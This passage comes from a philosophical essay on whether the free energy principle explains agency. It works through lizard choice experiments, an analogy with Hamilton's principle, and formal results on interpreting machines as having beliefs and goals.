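| Bacterium | no | yes |
| Tea drinker | yes | yes |

Under Beni and Friston's test, the robot has goals and the bacterium lacks advanced agency. Nave's test gives the opposite result for both. The robot's battery makes little difference, because if the robot fails to reach its charger and stops working, someone can recharge it a month later and it will continue from where it was.

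We can see what each test picks out by interfering with the two systems. If we block the robot's usual route, it can find another before it sets off. Its behaviour depends on an outcome it represents but has not yet reached, which is much of what we normally mean by having a goal. The bacterium can respond only after it meets a change in concentration, and it will swim towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't use.

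Suppose we change what each system heads for. If we rewrite the robot's P* so that it avoids the charger and sits in a corner, it will pursue the new goal as competently as the old one, and nothing in the robot makes the new goal worse for it. If we alter the bacterium's receptors so that it swims towards ethanol, it will go there and die. Altering the receptors doesn't change what the bacterium needs, so we can say that the new behaviour is bad for it without mentioning what we wanted from it.

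The two tests are better understood as answering different questions. Planning explains how a system can aim at something and miss, while self-production explains how an outcome can be good or bad for the system itself, whatever it aims at. Someone else chose the robot's goals, and the bacterium doesn't represent its needs as goals, so neither has goals of its own in the full sense that the tea drinker does.

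Nave's test doesn't rule out artificial agents in principle. A simulated metabolism on a laptop would fail, because the laptop's chips don't depend on the energy that flows through the simulation. A physical machine that constantly rebuilt its own unstable parts could pass. If it could also plan, it would meet both conditions, but its designers could still give it a P* that led it to neglect the rebuilding.

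## Does the principle explain agency or redescribe it?

The free energy principle describes the planning robot, the bacterium and a pendulum in the same way, so theorists had to add their own criteria to tell them apart. The principle may therefore explain nothing about agency and only restate what we already know about a system in terms of beliefs and surprisal.

A translation can be useful, but an explanation of why a lizard goes to the sun should also rule out some behavior. A theory that fits whatever the lizard does doesn't explain why it did one thing and not another. How much active inference rules out depends on whether we mean one model with a stated P*, a class of models, or the principle itself.

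### What would count against it?

Suppose the lizard knows that the sun feels warm nine times in ten, a wall five times in ten, and the shade two times in ten. We offer it two of these places at a time.

A single model is easy to refute. With P*(warm) = 0.9 and the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, the lizard should choose the sun over the shade 82% of the time and the wall over the shade 66% of the time. If it chose the sun over the shade in only 50 of 100 trials, we would have to reject the model.

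Suppose the lizard has a fixed P* over warm and cold and chooses by expected free energy, G, while the modeller can set P* and adjust how sharply the lizard favours the better plan. One choice frequency can't refute this class of models, because some P* will fit it, but two can. Every model in the class that gives 82% for the sun over the shade also gives 66% for the wall over the shade. A lizard that preferred the sun to the shade and the shade to the wall would refute the whole class. The modeller might then add a third outcome to P*, such as being seen by a hawk near the wall, which we could test by putting a net over the wall. But if the modeller adds a new outcome after every failure, the class no longer excludes anything.

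The principle itself is compatible with all these choices. It applies only to systems that meet certain conditions, and critics doubt that many do. But a lizard without a suitable Markov blanket would fall outside the principle's scope, so it wouldn't be a counterexample.

Passing such tests would not be enough to favour active inference over its rivals. An economist could give each outcome a utility of ln P* and turn expected utilities into probabilities by the same rule, and this model would also predict 82% and 66%. The two models make different predictions about the chute from the discussion of utility, which drops the lizard somewhere warm nine times in ten. The sun also feels warm nine times in ten, so the economist's model predicts that the lizard will choose each half the time, while the active inference model predicts that it will choose the chute 58% of the time. About 300 trials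 would probably be enough to tell which model is right, but neither result would count for or against the free energy principle.

### The comparison with mechanics

Defenders accept that experiments can't refute the principle. They compare it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, which nobody tests directly but which physicists use to derive much of classical mechanics.

To use Hamilton's principle, a physicist considers the paths an object could take between two points in a given time. For each path, they subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at every moment and add up the results to get the path's action. The object follows the path whose action hardly changes when the path changes slightly.

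Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. We can round gravity to 10 metres per second squared and compare paths that differ only in how high the ball rises. A path that peaks at 4 metres has an action of −32 joule-seconds, one that peaks at 5 metres has −33.3, and one that peaks at 6 metres has −32 again. The action levels off at 5 metres, so that is how high the ball goes. On the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6, the same calculation gives a height of 0.8 metres.

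The two answers differ because the energies differ. Physicists get the energies from other measurements, such as weighing the ball and timing a pendulum, so their prediction can fail. If the ball peaked at 6 metres, they would keep Hamilton's principle and look for another force, such as an elastic thread, which would have to show up in other experiments. Without independent measurements, the principle would rule out very little. In the 1890s, the mathematician Gaston Darboux showed that for a particle moving along a line, one can derive any equation of motion from the principle by choosing a suitable function in place of the energies.

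Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, also draw the comparison with least action, and accept that the energy function provides most of the explanation. Under the free energy principle, surprisal has this role. For the particle on a spring, we could find the surprisal independently by hanging a weight on the spring to measure its stiffness and calculating the noise strength from the liquid's temperature and drag. This would give a real prediction about where the particle will be, although ordinary statistical physics already gives the same prediction.

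For a lizard, there is no obvious counterpart to hanging a weight on the spring. We estimate the lizard's steady-state density by watching where it goes, which is what we wanted to explain. A density estimated in June might not fit July, but that would only show that the lizard's habits had changed. The comparison with mechanics therefore shows that a principle can be worth having even if nobody can test it directly, but it doesn't show that the free energy principle is worth having.

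Colombo and Wright note that writers have called the free energy principle a law of nature, an imperative, a tautology and an axiom, among other things. They argue that it can't be an underived axiom, because its supporters derive it from other claims. They suggest that it might instead be a constraint that every account of an organism's mechanisms must satisfy.

Conservation of energy is a constraint of this kind, and engineers use it to reject designs for perpetual motion machines. It is hard to name a mechanism for controlling a lizard's movements that the free energy principle would rule out in the same way. Colombo and Wright still want biologists to pursue the principle alongside research into mechanisms, because idealised and detailed models serve different purposes.

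### Whose model is it?

Andrews (2021) argues in *The math is not the territory* that it is a mistake to ask whether the principle is true. Andrews uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between a model's structure and its construal, which is what a scientist takes the structure to be about. For example, Alfred Lotka published equations in 1910 for chemical reactions that speed themselves up, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic when the First World War interrupted fishing. Measurements can count for or against the equations only once someone has decided whether a variable stands for a concentration or a number of fish.

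Andrews proposes using the name "free energy principle" only for the mathematics. The principle would then have no empirical content, which Andrews doesn't consider a fault, and we would have to judge each model built from it separately. This explains how people have used the principle to support incompatible views, such as that the mind is confined to the brain and that the mind extends beyond the brain. This reading also weakens the meaning of "preference". Andrews writes that a system prefers its usual states in the way that "a ball likes to roll downhill".

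Van Es (2020) writes in *Living models or life modelled?* that it is often unclear whether organisms use the models in this literature or whether the models are only tools scientists use to understand organisms. Van Es argues for the second view, a form of instrumentalism. Colombo and Wright quote a comparison by Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford that illustrates this view: aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly, but birds know nothing about aerodynamics.

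Andrews sees merit in instrumentalism but rejects van Es's argument for it. As Andrews reconstructs it, the argument is that a scientific model either represents something or counts as a model because of scientists' social practices, and an organism's generative model does neither. Andrews objects that many philosophers already deny that scientific models must represent anything. Andrews also argues that a generative model is just a joint probability distribution, which isn't what scientists usually mean by a model, so it needn't meet the conditions for being a scientific model.

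The dispute affects what we can conclude from a fitted P*. For an instrumentalist, 0.9 helps a modeller predict the lizard, and nothing in the lizard has to correspond to it. A realist thinks something in the lizard does correspond to it, even if the model describes it only roughly. Both expect the model to predict the lizard's choices, so successful predictions can't decide between them.

An experiment on the brain might give the realist good evidence. Suppose we found a group of cells that became more active whenever the lizard's fitted P*(warm) rose. The realist would have that evidence if stimulating the cells made the lizard choose the sun and the wall more often, in the proportions that a higher P* predicts, without changing its forecasts.

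Markov blankets raise the same problem. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. In a model of a river, for example, once we know the water level at a gauge, knowing how much rain fell in the hills may not help us predict flooding in the town below. But the gauge isn't a physical boundary of the river, as skin is of a body, and if the modeller adds a tributary that joins below the gauge, the water level there is no longer enough to make the rainfall data redundant.

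In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues call this statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and distinguish it from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. Scientists use Pearl blankets to make inferences with a model, whereas systems with Friston blankets are supposed to make inferences themselves. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist, so believing in them requires further philosophical assumptions.

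Critics sometimes accuse defenders of the principle of the map-territory fallacy, which is mistaking a feature of a model for a feature of the world. Ramstead and colleagues reply that this accusation is itself a fallacy. They say the principle describes systems only as if they made inferences, and that falsifiable claims come from specific models. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls the principle "a map of any possible map whatsoever" that a physical system might hold or that someone might make of the system.

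This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the mathematics requires a bacterium to calculate. But accepting it means accepting most of what the critics wanted to establish about agency. If systems only behave as if they had beliefs, the principle doesn't explain how any of them came to have real ones. And since the same "as if" description applies to both pendulums and people, the answer doesn't resolve Nave's dilemma.

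### An argument about usefulness

An untestable principle could still be valuable if it led researchers to good models. In the LessWrong post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes doubts that this one does. Byrnes likes the idea that the human cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors, so that someone who sees a ball fail to bounce won't expect it to bounce next time. That hypothesis is substantive partly because it could be false. Byrnes objects to extending the idea to the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

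Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents agree. He says this alone can't make it useless, because every proved theorem is a tautology in the same sense. But he says he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without mentioning the principle.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that some of his points are valid but that none is strong enough to justify abandoning the principle. It offers DishBrain, the cultured neurons that learned to play Pong, as an example of a concrete claim. It also adds its own criticism, that active inference can't be a fully general theory of agency because it can't yet handle "intrinsic contextuality" (roughly, judgements that depend on their context in a way that no single probability distribution can capture). A theory can still be useful without being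 fully general, as Newtonian mechanics is.

DishBrain is a fair example of the principle suggesting an experiment. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes's challenge, because we can state the hypothesis that neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable stimulation without mentioning free energy. If the cultures had not learned, the researchers would have had to doubt that hypothesis, but not the principle.

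### One machine, many beliefs

Saying that a system behaves as if it had beliefs is vague unless we know when that description is allowed. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a precise condition for a machine, meaning anything whose internal state changes when it receives an input. An observer chooses a model of where the inputs come from and assigns a belief to each internal state, using what is called an interpretation map. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

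One of their examples is a counter that tracks only the difference between two kinds of input. Suppose it goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. We can interpret it as inferring which of two coins somebody is tossing, where coin A favours heads exactly as strongly as coin B favours tails. Let p be coin A's chance of heads, and suppose the counter starts at 0 with both coins equally likely. Each head then multiplies the odds on coin A by p/(1 − p), and each tail divides them by the same factor. The table gives four interpretations of a counter that reads 2.

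| Coin A's chance of heads | Coin B's chance of heads | Belief that it is coin A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.012 |

All four interpretations are consistent, and so are infinitely many others. Nothing inside the counter determines how confident it is. The interpretation in the third row is trivial, because under it the counter never learns anything. The model doesn't have to be true either. We can interpret the counter as believing that it is watching one of two coins even if a child is pressing its buttons.

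But the condition excludes some interpretations. If the counter sticks at 3, another head leaves it in the same state, although Bayes' rule requires more confidence in the coin that favours heads. We can then no longer interpret the counter as being unsure which of two different coins it is watching. We can test by experiment whether a counter sticks, so the interpretation depends partly on facts about the machine.

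Virgo and colleagues also show that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. For example, a counter would have only trivial interpretations if noise could move it from any reading to any other, whatever the input. Living cells are noisy, so this exact condition may be too strict for them. The free energy principle allows approximate inference, but a theorist must then decide how poor an approximation can be before it stops counting as inference.

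### From beliefs to goals

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this approach to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and gets rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. A machine counts as solving the problem if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and its outputs are always the best actions given those beliefs.

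In one example, a machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine produces one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. If we interpret the number as a probability, it changes as Bayes' rule requires, and 0.1188 is the threshold where the best action changes in a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. However, the problem's rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. We could double them all, or set them all to zero, and the same outputs would still be optimal.

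McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict some things by treating them as rational agents. McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's outward behaviour, meaning what it would do after any sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment for the system and decides what counts as success in it. This interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once.

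For any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment in which it is the only optimal behaviour. An observer can construct one by supposing that any departure from the behaviour would make success impossible. We could then explain why a stone lies still by saying that it believes any movement would prevent it from achieving its goal. Random behaviour can also be optimal in some environment, but it is never the only optimal behaviour, because each of the deterministic behaviours it mixes would do equally well.

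We can't identify agents by looking for behaviour that fits some goal, because all behaviour does. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank interpretations, so it gives no reason to prefer the claim that a lizard likes warmth to the story about the stone.

What we take an agent to believe depends on what we take it to want, and vice versa. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once, and its first move succeeds with probability 0.9. If that move succeeded, only action A could bring a second success. If it failed, only action B could bring the first. The agent can't tell which happened, and its best choice is B, because a second success would be worth nothing. An observer who assumed the agent wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly infer from this choice that it believed its first move had probably failed.

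We can interpret this choice in two ways. We can describe the agent's goal as succeeding at least once from now on, but then we must say it believes it hasn't succeeded yet, although the odds are nine to one that it has. Or we can attribute the ordinary Bayesian belief to it and change the goal, so that a second success no longer counts. The behaviour is the same either way, so an observer can't determine what the agent believes without also determining what it wants.

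*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about systems that keep themselves or their surroundings within limits. An observer can interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly. These beliefs specify only which states are possible, not how probable they are.

Suppose a heater switches on when a room cools to 20 degrees and off when it warms to 24, and the temperature changes one degree at a time. Once the heater settles into this cycle, the room is between 20 and 23 degrees when it is on and between 21 and 24 when it is off. These ranges can serve as its beliefs. An observer can say that its goal is to keep the room between 20 and 24 degrees, or between 19 and 25, or above freezing, since it achieves all of these. The theorem doesn't determine which one is its goal. It also applies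 only to goals that a system achieves, so it doesn't cover the goal of someone who goes to the fridge for milk and finds none.

On this account, even a doorstop has a belief, though it never changes because the doorstop has only one state. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues think that many systems of interest lie between these extremes, and that we needn't take the trivial interpretations seriously.

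They list three choices an observer has to make: where the system's boundary is, what the system is trying to do, and how it is doing it. One could try to remove the observer by studying every possible set of choices or by scoring them numerically. Another option is to follow the enactivists and count a state as good if the system still exists in it. Every organism would then have the goal of survival, but this would follow from our definition of good states, not from the theorem.

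### Measuring the goal first

To explain a lizard's behaviour by what it wants, we need evidence about its P* that doesn't come from that behaviour. This is difficult mainly because, as in the umbrella example, we can't separate what an agent wants from what it believes by looking at its choices alone. An experimenter can partly control for the lizard's beliefs by letting it visit each place until it has had every chance to learn how often it feels warm there.

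Offering the lizard more than one kind of choice also helps. When choosing between sun and shade, a lizard with P*(warm) = 0.9 behaves the same as one with P*(warm) = 0.675 whose choices are three times as sharp. But if we offer them certain warmth or the chute, the first should take the chute 53% of the time and the second 68%. We could estimate P* from both kinds of choice, then keep it fixed and predict what the lizard will do in a new situation. The prediction would still assume that the lizard chooses by G, but it could turn out to be wrong.

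Biologists already do something like this with real lizards. They put a lizard in a laboratory enclosure that is warm at one end and cool at the other, keep predators and prey out, and record the body temperatures it selects. Then they measure the temperatures of wild lizards and of hollow copper models placed around the habitat, which show how warm an animal would get if it ignored heat. If the wild lizards stay closer than the models to the temperatures selected in the laboratory, their preference helps explain where they go. They may not, for example because basking would take too much time.

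Such a study can establish what a lizard prefers without the free energy principle. For the principle to constrain the lizard's goals, someone would have to derive P* from facts about the lizard's body, history or surroundings. The habit of treating usual states as goals suggests the hypothesis that P* matches the mix of sensations typical of the lizard's natural habitat.

Suppose lizards of this species feel warm 78% of the time in the wild, and we already know that they follow the standard choice rule. The hypothesis then gives P*(warm) = 0.78 and predicts that a lizard will choose the sun over the shade 71% of the time. If it chose the sun 82% of the time over enough trials, the hypothesis would be false. The principle as it stands doesn't imply this hypothesis, so refuting the hypothesis wouldn't refute the principle. To constrain what animals want, the principle would have to imply a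 hypothesis like this, and experiments on lizards could then refute the principle.
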